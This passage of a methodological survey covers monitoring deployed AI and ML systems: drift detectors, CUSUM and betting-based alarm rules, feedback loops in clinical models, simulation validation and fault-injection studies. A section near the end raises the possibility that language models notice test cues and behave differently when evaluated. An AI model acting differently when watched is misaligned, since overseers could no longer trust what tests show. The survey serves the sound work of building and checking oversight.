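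Singh concludes that PSI suits only batches of more than about 200 records. That threshold may not hold for other data. If an alarm requires only one of 14 independent features to have a PSI above 0.2, the standard approximation predicts alarms on nearly every day with 50 records, on about 7 days in 30 with 100 records, and on almost none with 150. Singh's counts for 100 and 150 records, 29 and 12.2, are much higher. Rare categories could be the reason, since a small batch may contain no records from them and an empty bin can add a lot to the index. A hospital would do better to draw batches from its own past data and count the alarms.

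Singh also tested detection by gradually raising the ages in the data over ten days. When the final increase was 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and took 2.0 days on average to raise its first. With a five-year increase, the figures were 30% and 7.4 days. MMD had among the fewest false alarms in the first experiment but detected none of the shifts, so a low false alarm rate alone doesn't show that an alarm rule works well.

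Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and lowered sensitivity, but the study's tables do not match this claim. For KS, MMD and LSDD, the corrected and uncorrected false alarm counts are identical at all ten batch sizes, and the detection results include only the uncorrected versions. Singh also gives the wrong corrected threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 14 features gives about 0.0036, not about 0.007, which would be right for seven features.

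One possible explanation is that the MMD and LSDD rows mistakenly come from the stricter 0.7% threshold instead of the 5% one. Each method runs one test a day, so at 5% each should have raised about 75 false alarms over the 1,500 simulated days (ten batch sizes × five seeds × 30 days). The tables imply 9 for MMD and 17 for LSDD, and about 10 or 11 would be normal at 0.7%. If the rows do come from the stricter threshold, an engineer who uses the standard 5% should expect many more false alarms than the table suggests. The PSI results don't depend on this threshold, so they are unaffected.

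### Adding up small signs

A rule that looks at one reading at a time ignores the fact that several slightly bad readings in a row are more worrying than one. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence. If $x(t)$ is the error rate at check $t$, the rule keeps a running score

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\ S(t-1) + x(t) - k\bigr)$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ goes above a limit $h$. The score rises when the error rate is above the allowance $k$ and falls when it is below. Designers often put $k$ halfway between the normal error rate and the one they want to detect.

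Suppose the triage tool normally has an error rate of 0.08 and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 0.12. The hospital sets $k = 0.10$ and $h = 0.06$.

| Check | Error rate | Above or below $k$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.13 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 0.08 |

The alarm is raised at the fifth check, because at the fourth the score equals the limit but does not exceed it. No single reading was higher than 0.13, so a rule that triggers only when the error rate is above 0.14 would not yet have raised an alarm.

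The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good months does not delay the response to a later decline. The score also gives a rough date for the change, here the second check, because it was last at zero just before the bad readings began.

The choice of $h$ sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The next table compares two CUSUM rules with two simple limits for a random sample of 50 cases a week. The figures are exact for this sampling model, and the CUSUM delays apply when the score is zero at the time of the change.

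| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise from 0.08 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 0.14 | 23 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| CUSUM, $h = 0.06$ | 29 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| One reading above 0.16 | 60 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, $h = 0.10$ | 85 weeks | 5.9 weeks |

With the lower limit, the CUSUM rule is only slightly better than a simple threshold. Its advantage is clearer when the hospital wants fewer false alarms. CUSUM with $h = 0.10$ raises fewer false alarms than a simple threshold with a limit of 0.16, and it detects the rise more than a week sooner. The choice hardly matters for large shocks, since either of these two rules would nearly always catch the two-week data fault in the 26-week trace during the fault's first week.

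Even when the average time to a false alarm is 85 weeks, the chance of one in the first 26 weeks is roughly one in four.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

These rules assume that the hospital can find out whether a prediction was right, but in medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 60 of them would return without extra care. If doctors ignore the model, 60% of its flags turn out to be correct. If they come to trust it and give all 100 patients a follow-up appointment that prevents half of the returns, only 30% of its flags turn out to be correct. The model is as good as before, but a monitor that counts correct flags would raise an alarm.

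In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied the obvious remedy of counting only patients who received no extra treatment. The model rated most of these patients as low-risk, so its overall error rate among them changes whenever doctors change how much they rely on it. The researchers therefore monitor how often the outcome occurs among untreated patients with the same predicted risk.

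They show that this comparison works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that any bias from doctors acting on unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, stays constant over time.

Their monitor is a version of CUSUM that recalculates its alarm limit as data arrive. In simulations, they aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The monitor had to estimate the model's normal behaviour from a starting dataset, so the actual rate was higher when that dataset was small and approached 10% as it grew. A simple CUSUM on the overall misclassification rate raised far more false alarms when the simulated doctors began to follow the model more closely.

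After a large change in the patients, continually retraining the model on new data delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a smaller change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often corrected the model first. Counting those corrected runs as missed changes would penalise the monitor for a problem that retraining had already solved.

Doctors' trust could also hide a real decline. In one simulation, the change affected mainly high-risk patients, and doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This left few affected patients in the untreated group, so the alarm came much later. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference.

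Detection was also weaker when the second condition failed. In the worst case, doctors changed how they used unrecorded information at the moment the model got worse, and the power to detect the decline fell by 30%. The researchers consider this coincidence unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the decline began.

In a follow-up study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examined what a hospital should monitor. They simulated a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital and compared three criteria. The first is the average share of correct predictions, calculated separately for patients flagged as high-risk and low-risk. The second is the same share within chosen subgroups. The third and strictest requires that the predicted risks are not overconfident for any subgroup.

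The researchers applied each criterion both to data in which doctors decide who gets a follow-up appointment and to data in which follow-up is assigned at random with known probabilities. Because the probabilities are known, a patient who went without follow-up, and had a one-in-five chance of doing so, can be counted five times to stand in for similar patients who received it. This made six procedures, and they added a naive one that ignores the effect of treatment.

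They ran all seven procedures in 12 settings. The settings varied in which treatment the change affected, who it affected (everyone, a known subgroup, or a subgroup that the monitor had defined wrongly), and how much risks shifted (10 or 20 percentage points). The naive procedure detected the change fastest when it affected the whole population, but could be among the slowest in other settings. Among the six adjusted procedures, the strict criterion consistently had the most power. Which of the other two criteria had more power depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a known subgroup.

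Randomising care sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without. This was because doctors making their own decisions chose no follow-up more often, which produced more data on that group. For the strict criterion, randomised and ordinary data gave similar results. Feng and colleagues suggest that monitoring this criterion on ordinary data would be reasonable in their example, so the hospital would not have to randomise care.

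Under the strict criterion, an alarm may mean only that the model was overconfident in some small group from the start, so the hospital might have to recalibrate the model before using the criterion. Staff would also find such an alarm harder to interpret than a fall in the share of correct predictions.

### Rules that allow continuous checking

In 2023, Feng and colleagues left monitors based on "anytime" inference for future work. Such monitors let a hospital check the evidence as often as it likes without raising the chance of a false alarm above a fixed limit.

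Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that the triage tool's error rate is above 8%. After each labelled case, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 if the tool was wrong and shrinks by a factor of 0.957 if it was right. If the error rate is exactly 8%, the average factor is

$$0.08 \times 1.5 + 0.92 \times 0.957 \approx 1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to gain. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. If the hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, whether staff look once a year or after every case.

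If the error rate rises to 12% at the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 314 cases, or just over six weeks at 50 cases a week. A later change takes much longer to detect. After 26 good weeks, the wealth has typically shrunk to about 1/60,000, and it then takes 29 bad weeks to reach 20. Practical methods reduce this problem by adjusting the bets or by adding up the wealth of many imaginary bettors who start on different dates. Fresh starts weaken the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

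*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to deployed AI models. Earlier methods of this type, called conformal test martingales, bet that new cases look stranger than past ones, for example because the model's errors are larger. They raise an alarm at any change in the data, even a harmless one. WATCH reweights past cases so that they resemble the new ones. If patients over 80 become more common, past patients over 80 count for more, and WATCH raises no alarm as long as the reweighting accounts for the change.

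A second bettor uses only the inputs, which helps identify the cause. If both bettors produce strong evidence of change, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main bettor does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed (concept drift).

In one test on medical spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless change in the mix of people after 500 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard method's evidence crossed the alarm limit anyway, while WATCH's did not.

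WATCH also detected harmful changes quickly. On three datasets it took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier method that tracks how often prediction intervals miss and has the same 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The unweighted version was equally fast, so the weights help by preventing needless alarms. With fresh starts and an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 cases. Prinster and colleagues describe this as significantly faster than a competing method that updates after every case, but on the second dataset the competitor took 154 cases, about the same as WATCH.

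The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out an assumption that a central theorem needs, and the fifth includes a counterexample to the original theorem with only three observations. The missing assumption is that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. This holds in the setting the researchers tested, so their experimental results remain valid. The false alarm guarantee also assumes that the weights are exactly right, but WATCH estimates them from data. The researchers leave the effect of approximate weights to later work.

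More specialised monitors have followed. Farran uses betting to test whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. In tests on a standard synthetic benchmark, it detected about as many changes as the best alternatives, but took substantially longer when only part of the data had changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for models that predict which borrowers will default. The monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and examines which loans defaulted. It would therefore raise an alarm if a model lost its ability to rank borrowers, but not if a recession raised the odds of default equally for all of them.

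### When the labels change instead of the tool

All methods that use labels can fail if the source of the labels changes. Suppose a stricter neurologist takes over the monthly reviews. The tool's measured accuracy falls and triggers an alarm, even though only the reviewing standard has changed.

Li proposes mixing in a fixed set of old cases with settled human labels and having the current judge rescore them. Changes in the product cannot affect these cases, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. A second bettor monitors these scores. If both bettors raise an alarm within a set window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced one version of the judging model with another, the rule was correct in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs in a second set of experiments on summaries.

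A hospital could do the same by slipping 20 old scans into each review. But if the tool and the neurologist both change at about the same time, the rule attributes the problem to the neurologist, and the hospital may overlook a real decline in the tool. Staff would need to check the tool again after resolving the question about the labels.

### When the guarantee does not hold

A limit on false alarms is guaranteed only when its assumptions hold. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, put a betting monitor in charge of software that continuously corrects forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. With the limit set at 5%, the guarantee would have allowed false alarms in about seven of 135 runs on data to which they had added no errors, but the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135. On artificial data whose order carried no information,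 it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

Some of the 135 alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. To remove that possibility, Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with a fixed, smooth pattern and random noise. It raised between 33 and 42 alarms in each of the 60 runs. The data had not drifted, so the alarms came from how the system produced the scores being monitored. The experiment does not show which part of the system was responsible.

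The alarms also increased forecast errors. Each one made the software react more strongly to new data, and repeated alarms kept it in this state during one unusual episode in the weather data. With one of the three forecasting models, the peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the error exceeded the limit for stopping a run in all six runs.

Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor exactly as deployed, on data without any change, over the full period of intended use, and publishing the number of alarms. For the triage tool, the test traces would need not only independent noise around a fixed accuracy but also the features that make readings depend on one another, such as overlapping samples, seasonal patterns in the patients and a model that the provider retrains on its own recent cases.

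## What can a simulated result establish?

Every simulated finding is conditional: if the system changes in the way the generator simulates, the monitor will behave as it did in the simulation. For example, if a fault in the triage tool lasts two weeks and starts at a random time, a hospital that checks every four weeks has a 50% chance of checking during the fault. More runs can estimate that probability to any desired precision, but they can't show whether real faults last two weeks, which requires evidence from hospitals.

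### Checking the code and checking the assumptions

A simulated result can be wrong because the code doesn't do what its designer intended, or because the designer's assumptions don't fit the world. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking the code and "validation" to mean checking the assumptions.

Verification needs no real data. The designer of the 26-week trace can switch off the noise and confirm that accuracy is 0.900 in week 10, or generate 10,000 traces with an average of one shock each and confirm that about 37% contain none. A similar check would have caught the mistake in Modgil's earlier simulations, where the replay software set the time between actions to zero.

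*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) shows why such checks matter. The study injected faults into the connection between AI agents and their outside tools, but 55 of the 450 runs that should have contained faults received none. The agents' average score for completing tasks was 60% lower than in the comparison runs when those 55 runs were included, and 67% lower when they were excluded.

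Leaving out the 55 runs is not necessarily better, because the remaining runs may over-represent agents that use their tools a lot. The number of faults an agent meets depends partly on its own behaviour. The study publishes both figures, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

A correctly delivered fault can still be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome even though the agents had different information. One agent may have ignored data that contradicted the fault, while the other never saw any. A hospital's monitor can miss a fault because nobody took a measurement that week or because the alarm limit was too loose. A simulation should record which cause applied, since more frequent checks would help only with the missing measurement.

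### Uses that need few assumptions

One possible trace, even an atypical one, is enough to show that a monitor can fail. On the 26-week trace, eight-weekly checks starting in week 0 missed the data fault, so this schedule doesn't always find such faults. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, distinguish between simulations that show a method can work and those that try to break it. They consider both useful, and recommend unrealistically extreme conditions for finding out when and how a method fails. Injected faults serve the same purpose. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies communication between AI agents, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

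Simulation is also good for comparing monitors, because the designer can run them on identical traces. Suppose monitor A detects a decline in 80% of 1,000 traces and monitor B in 76%. If each had its own 1,000 traces, the difference of 4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be partly luck. If both ran on the same traces, and A caught 60 declines that B missed while B caught 20 that A missed, the difference would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be only 0.9 points. The result still depends on the generator, which may favour one of the monitors.

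A designer can find out which assumptions a conclusion depends on by changing them. Weekly checks coincide with more faults than four-weekly checks if faults last two weeks, but not if every fault lasts at least four weeks. The hospital therefore needs to know how long faults last before it pays for weekly checks on these grounds. If a large change in a parameter barely affects the result, an error in that parameter matters less. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for models of catastrophic AI risk.

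Changing one assumption at a time can miss how assumptions interact. Checking weekly instead of every four weeks cuts the average wait after a lasting change by three quarters when labels arrive immediately, but by only a tenth when they take 13 weeks. A designer who tried only immediate labels would overestimate the benefit of weekly checks when labels are late. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to vary factors together where computing time allows.

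They also list planning sample sizes as a use of simulation. Suppose the tool's normal accuracy is 0.92 and the hospital wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 0.88 in a single check, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The neurologist has to judge about 470 cases, by the normal approximation. Detecting a fall to 0.90 would take about 1,700 cases. Simulation can extend this calculation to situations that no simple formula covers, such as late labels or several checks in a row. The required number of cases still depends on the size of decline the hospital wants to detect, which is a clinical decision.

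### What a generator cannot supply

Simulation can't show how often real faults occur, and without that number a hospital can't tell how much to trust an alarm. Suppose that in a simulation, a monitor raises an alarm for 80% of AI tools that get worse within six months and for 9% of those that don't. If half of all real tools get worse in that time, about 90% of the tools with alarms will have got worse. If only one tool in 50 gets worse, the figure is about 15%, and staff should respond to the alarms very differently.

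Designers often choose such numbers without using data. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of the journal *Statistics in Medicine*. Of the 97 that generated data from a statistical model with chosen parameters, 69 based the parameters on no data, 27 based them on data and one based them partly on data. Choosing parameters without data is reasonable for a study that looks for conditions where a method fails, but not for one that predicts how many alarms a hospital will receive. The most careful study in the review took its settings from 14,886 meta-analyses in published medical reviews.

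A generator also can't show whether real-world labels are right, because in a synthetic trace the designer decides which recommendations are correct. If neurologists systematically misjudge a certain kind of stroke, their labels will make the real tool look better or worse than it is. A simulation will reproduce this error only if the designer already suspects it.

A simulation can also fail to reveal requirements missing from the trustworthiness profile. If the profile has no measure of how often doctors override the tool, and the generator produces only the measures in the profile, every simulated monitor will look complete. Comparing the list of requirements with actual complaints and accidents is more likely to reveal the gap than running more traces.

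### Random error and wrong assumptions

A simulation estimates a rate by counting outcomes across runs, so its result has random error. The standard error has the same formula as for a hospital's accuracy readings, with independent runs in place of cases. For the two-week fault and four-weekly checks, the true rate under the generator's assumptions is 50%, the rate at which the standard error is largest for a given number of runs.

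| Runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

With five runs, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the check coincides with the fault in at most one of them, which would make the schedule look far worse than it is. Singh's comparison of drift detectors used five random seeds for each setting. That was enough to show that one index raised an alarm every day, but not enough to rank detectors that raised alarms on one or two days in 150.

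Designers can choose the number of runs in advance. *Model-based standardization using multiple imputation* uses this calculation to justify 1,000 simulated datasets per scenario, because the error would be at most 1.58 points. *A comparison of the statistical performance of different meta-analysis models* starts from a required standard error of 0.5 points. For a rate of about 95%, the formula gives 1,900 runs, and the researchers used 2,000. Yet Morris and colleagues observe that few reports of simulation studies acknowledge that different random numbers would give different results.

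More runs reduce only this random error. If real faults last one week instead of two, a check every four weeks has a 25% chance of falling during a fault. A million runs that still assume two-week faults would give about 50%, which is 25 points too high, and the standard error of 0.05 points would make that wrong estimate look more reliable.

It would be more honest to also report the range of results across plausible generators. If faults could last from one to three weeks, the chance that a check happens during a fault is between 25% and 75%. The hospital can narrow that range only by finding out how long real faults last.

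### When the test contains its own answer

A test is circular if the same rule produces both the answers and the labels used to mark them. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 random pairs of accuracy and subgroup gap, assigns each a level using the rule from the earlier example, and trains a decision tree on the results. The tree's cutoffs will be very close to 0.68, 0.90 and 0.05, and the tree will agree with the rule on nearly every new pair. This shows that the tree-building software works, but not that 0.90 is the right cutoff for a stroke tool, because the tree would have recovered a cutoff of 0.80 just as well if the rule had used it.

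The same caution applies to synthetic traces like those in Ferrario's July 2026 methodology. When a formula labels these traces, high agreement between the decision tree and the labels shows only that the tree has found the formula. Labels from clinicians who had never seen the formula would be a harder test. A designer without clinicians can at least change 10% of the labels at random and see how far the tree's cutoffs move, since the formula doesn't determine that result in advance.

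Testing an alarm rule only on the change it was designed to detect is a milder form of circularity, and it can make the rule look faster than it would be on smaller changes. With the higher of its two limits, the cumulative-sum rule in the earlier example took 5.9 weeks on average to detect the rise it was designed for, from an error rate of 0.08 to 0.12. If the error rate rises only to 0.10, the same rule takes about 14 weeks.

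### A test with five injected faults

In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) studies groups of AI agents that handle tasks such as customer outreach and message routing. Liu's framework combines 20 signals into a score from 0 to 100, called the Trust Margin, and predicts how the score will change. Liu injected five faults into isolated test copies of the system and reports that the predictions were very accurate.

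| Fault | Predicted fall in score | Measured fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin failure | 8.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| Memory exhaustion | 12.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| Surge of user sessions | 15.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Tools calling each other in a loop | 18.2 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Repeated switching between models | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 |

These figures test the framework only if Liu fixed the predictions before each fault, and the results table gives no dates. Predictions calculated or adjusted afterwards would only describe the results. The study also describes the experiment inconsistently. The introduction lists context contamination and configuration drift among the five faults, the results list the ones in the table, and the discussion and conclusion each give a different list again. The overview gives the range of score changes as 6.8 to 18.2, but that is the predicted range, and the measured range is 7.0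 to 17.9. The evaluation chapter even states that the evaluation used no artificially injected anomalies.

The "measured fall" is a fall in the framework's own score, so the experiment compares one output of the framework with another. To simulate the plugin failure, Liu switched off data collection that the score relies on. The framework then applied a penalty for missing data, so at least part of the fall came from its own formula, whether or not the agents did worse work. Someone who didn't know which fault was present could have counted the correctly completed tasks to check whether the score tracks how well the agents work.

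Liu recognises this problem in a related experiment with seven test environments, warning of a "structural self-validation risk" because the predictions and the results came from the same synthetic data. Installing the framework's monitoring plugins there made the prediction errors 139% to 218% larger. Liu interprets this increase as a sign that the score had begun to respond to real degradation. That may be right, but small errors in the five-fault experiment also counted in the framework's favour. Unless the researcher states beforehand which result would count against the framework, small and large errors can both be read as successes.

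The framework was much worse at forecasting in normal use. Over eight hours, its best method had an average error of 1.228 points, compared with 1.229 for assuming that the score would stay the same. In the 88 cases where the score changed by at least five points, the method's error was 5.95 points, compared with 5.87 for assuming no change. Forecasting an unexpected fault is harder than predicting the effect of a known one, so these errors aren't directly comparable with the 0.2 to 0.3 points in the test copies. But they show that the small errors in the test copies are weak evidence of how early a hospital or company would learn of a problem.

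The best method predicted a fall in the score every time, so it got the direction of change right in the 76.8% of cases where the score fell. Liu argues that the method is more useful for predicting direction, but always guessing a fall would have been just as accurate.

The study also reports that a newer set of warnings covered all 18 simulated scenarios, up from 4 with the old system. The mildest warning comes on when a measure called tool density is below 80 or another measure is below 75. In 150 sampled normal records from live use, tool density averaged 72.1, which is low enough to trigger the warning. A warning that is often on will coincide with many faults by chance. Liu has not yet measured the false alarm rate over months of operation.

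### Does the system behave the same way during a test?

Fault injection assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. An image model with fixed settings will normally give the same output for the same scan in a test and in real use. The doctors may behave differently, because people who know they are in a drill tend to check more carefully.

Language models might also notice details typical of tests, such as invented names or an unusually tidy series of tasks, and respond differently. Jackson and colleagues raise a related concern about using language models instead of human experts to estimate AI risks: the models' estimates could become biased as they become more capable and perhaps more aware of being evaluated. They raise this as a possibility, without measuring how often models recognise tests or change their behaviour when they do.

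Generating traces from equations only partly avoids the problem of a system noticing that it is being tested. No system is running, so none can notice the test, but the designer may have taken the error rates from earlier tests in which the system behaved unusually well. Engineers could include the same test cases in the system's ordinary work, unannounced, and check whether it behaves differently there.

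### Reporting a simulation so that others can judge it

Morris and colleagues propose planning and reporting simulation studies with a structure called ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity a method is supposed to find. The table applies this structure to a test of the hospital's monitor.

| Element | What the report would state |
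|---|---|
| Aims | Whether weekly checks of 50 cases detect a drop in level sooner than four-weekly checks of 200 |
| Data-generating mechanisms | The rules for gradual loss, shocks, updates and noise, with each number and where it came from |
| Estimands | The tool's true level each week and the date of any change |
| Methods | The schedules and alarm rules under comparison |
| Performance measures | False alarms over 26 weeks, share of drops detected and detection delay, each with its simulation error |

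They also advise researchers to publish their code and store the random number generator's state before each run, so that others can recreate an odd result. One pitfall they list is confusing the information available in the simulator with the information available to the method under test. For example, a designer who restarts a monitor in the week of the change is using a date that no hospital would have.

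ADEMP makes a simulation's assumptions visible, but the generator can still be bad. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Modellers would then review the assumptions affected by new evidence, such as an incident or a more capable model. How good the generator must be also depends on its use. A rough one may be adequate for deciding which of two schedules to try first, but not for certifying that a monitor will miss fewer than 5% of dangerous faults.

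Workshop participants also said that an organisation should not audit a developer it has previously provided services to. Some suggested that developers build the basic risk models and outsiders use independent information to challenge those models. A provider could follow the same principle by finalising the alarm rule before the hospital or an auditor chooses the simulated faults, so that it cannot tune the rule to the test.

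### The case for simple generators

Jackson and colleagues report scepticism among their participants about whether a credible simulation has to be very detailed, with realistic patients, doctors, scanners and software. A detailed model needs more data and stronger assumptions, and where data are scarce it can give a false sense of accuracy. In the weekly generator for the triage tool, a doctor can see that accuracy falls by 0.004 a week and object that this is too slow, but would have trouble finding the equivalent assumption in a simulated hospital with 300 parameters.

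A simple generator can mislead when it leaves out something that affects the conclusion, such as the shared network failure that lowers accuracy and stops the logs at the same time. Running several simple generators helps only if they differ in the assumption that matters. Jackson and colleagues treat agreement between different models as a reason for more confidence, but ten generators that all assume independent shocks would produce matching results with the same error.

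A designer can start with a simple simulation and add one complication at a time. If adding a shared network failure doesn't change how two monitors rank, the hospital can ignore that detail when choosing between them. If it reverses the ranking, the hospital knows to check its own records for weeks when the tool and its logs failed together.

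## What have tests outside simulation shown, and what would external validation require?

Hospital records can show whether a simulation left out something important. External validation goes further by testing a monitor on real systems, events and people that played no part in its design. Researchers have done little of it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. Only 14, or 5.3%, were mainly about whether a system and the evidence for it stay valid over time, compared with 105 about how well agents behave and perform. Eight of the 14 used assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable, and two used monitors on running systems.

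These figures are rough because a single reviewer chose which papers to include and each paper counts under only one heading. For example, a paper listed under security that also covers drift isn't counted in the 14. The review also covers only agents, so it provides little evidence about image classifiers such as the triage tool.

The gap seems just as wide in medicine. Mirto and colleagues cite a review that found drift monitoring almost entirely absent from 49 healthcare agents. Published tests of a medical monitor against dated changes in real hospitals are hard to find. Bilionis and colleagues used real diabetes records in date order, but they compared ways of retraining a model and did not test a monitor.

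### Robot monitors on recorded runs

Robots are convenient for testing monitors because a person can usually see whether each attempt succeeded. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robot arms that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt, the monitor calculates a risk score from the model's internal activity and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. After the attempt, it uses the outcome, success or failure, to adjust how it calculates the score.

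An alarm is false if the robot goes on to succeed. The researchers wanted false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, so they adjusted the threshold $\tau$ after each success. If $M$ is the highest score during that attempt,

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - 0.1\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[M > \tau]$ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where about one success in ten triggers an alarm. When the researchers also updated the threshold after failures, it rose too far. On one set of tasks, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

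The researchers first tested the monitor in a simulator, where they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera and wore down the gripper. The false alarm rate was close to the target on all six sets of tasks, at between 8.2% and 8.9%. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

The rule updates the threshold only after successes, and under the double change the robots failed in 45% to 78% of attempts. Each condition lasted 60 attempts, so a failure rate of 77% left about 14 successes for updating the threshold. The rule guarantees that after $N$ successes the average false alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target. That margin is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but after 14 it is more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any false alarm rate. The guarantee also applies to the average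 over the whole deployment, so the rate can be far from the target for a week even if the average is close to it.

Jadhav and colleagues ran a test closer to real use, with 434 recorded runs of real robot arms that people had marked as successes or failures. They represented a change by joining recordings of one task to recordings of another task or of a different version of the robot's model. No robot went through these changes in service, and no alarm stopped a robot. They built 40 changes from recordings of 14 models, so many of the changes share runs and the 40 are not independent.

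They measured how often a failed run had a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After a switch, a frozen monitor that never learned from new outcomes averaged 0.54, and the learning monitor averaged 0.66. Both were at 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor was at 0.71 and the frozen one at 0.51. Before any switch, the learning monitor was worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.62, so a robot whose work rarely changes might be better off with the frozen monitor.

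The researchers sensibly reported no false alarm rate for real robots. For each sequence of real runs, they set aside only five runs to choose the starting threshold. With $n$ successful runs, the lowest false alarm rate their method can target is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 10% needs at least nine successes. Even if all five runs succeeded, the lowest possible target would be 17%. The researchers used a target of 50%.

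The real recordings also changed which version of the monitor looked best. One version learned its starting weights from the first few runs, while the main version started from the frozen monitor and moved away from it gradually. The first version scored slightly higher on four of the five simulated test sets, although the difference was clear on only one. On the real recordings, the main version was ahead by 0.029 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.047), so an engineer who chose by the simulated scores would have picked the weaker version. There were only ten real runs to learn from at the start, compared with 140 in simulation, and this may explain the reversal better than any difference between real and simulated robots.

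A hospital could not copy this monitor directly. The robot's monitor receives the outcome after every attempt, but a hospital may not know for weeks whether a transfer was right.

### People using a system with injected faults

Designers who simulate people have to assume how they react when a system gets worse. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested this with a chatbot that compares a score for the user's trust with a score for the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. Fifteen people used the chatbot, five each for tasks in hiring, finance and law, and it logged 144 steps.

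Much of the system was staged. A hidden operator altered some prompts so that the chatbot's answers would contain flaws, and decided how serious each flaw was, which determined how far the machine's score fell. The participants did not know about the operator and worked on artificial data.

In 16 of the 25 cases in which the machine's score fell, the participant's trust score did not change. When it did change, the direction varied. It fell by 0.068 on average among hiring experts and rose by 0.053 among people without a finance background doing finance tasks. If the 25 cases were independent, the 95% interval for the share with no change would run from about 43% to 82%, but several cases came from the same person, so the true uncertainty is larger.

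The unchanged scores don't prove that people missed the flaws. Nobody independently measured how much worse the answers were, so some participants may have been right to carry on as before. The decision to accept or reject an answer makes up about 85% of each update to the trust score, and ratings make up the rest. Someone who notices a small flaw and reasonably accepts the answer anyway can therefore end up with a similar trust score to someone who overlooked it. Participants could also see the scores on screen, which may have influenced their ratings.

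The testbed sessions revealed two problems with the alarm rule. The machine's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' trust started between 0.54 and 0.75. Every session therefore began with the system reporting too little trust. The designers could have found this problem without running any sessions, but finding the second took real users. They had set the strictest alarm limit for legal tasks, where mistakes seemed most serious, yet those tasks had the fewest alarms because the gaps between the machine's score and participants' trust were smaller. Across all tasks, the alarm was on at 103 of the 144 steps.

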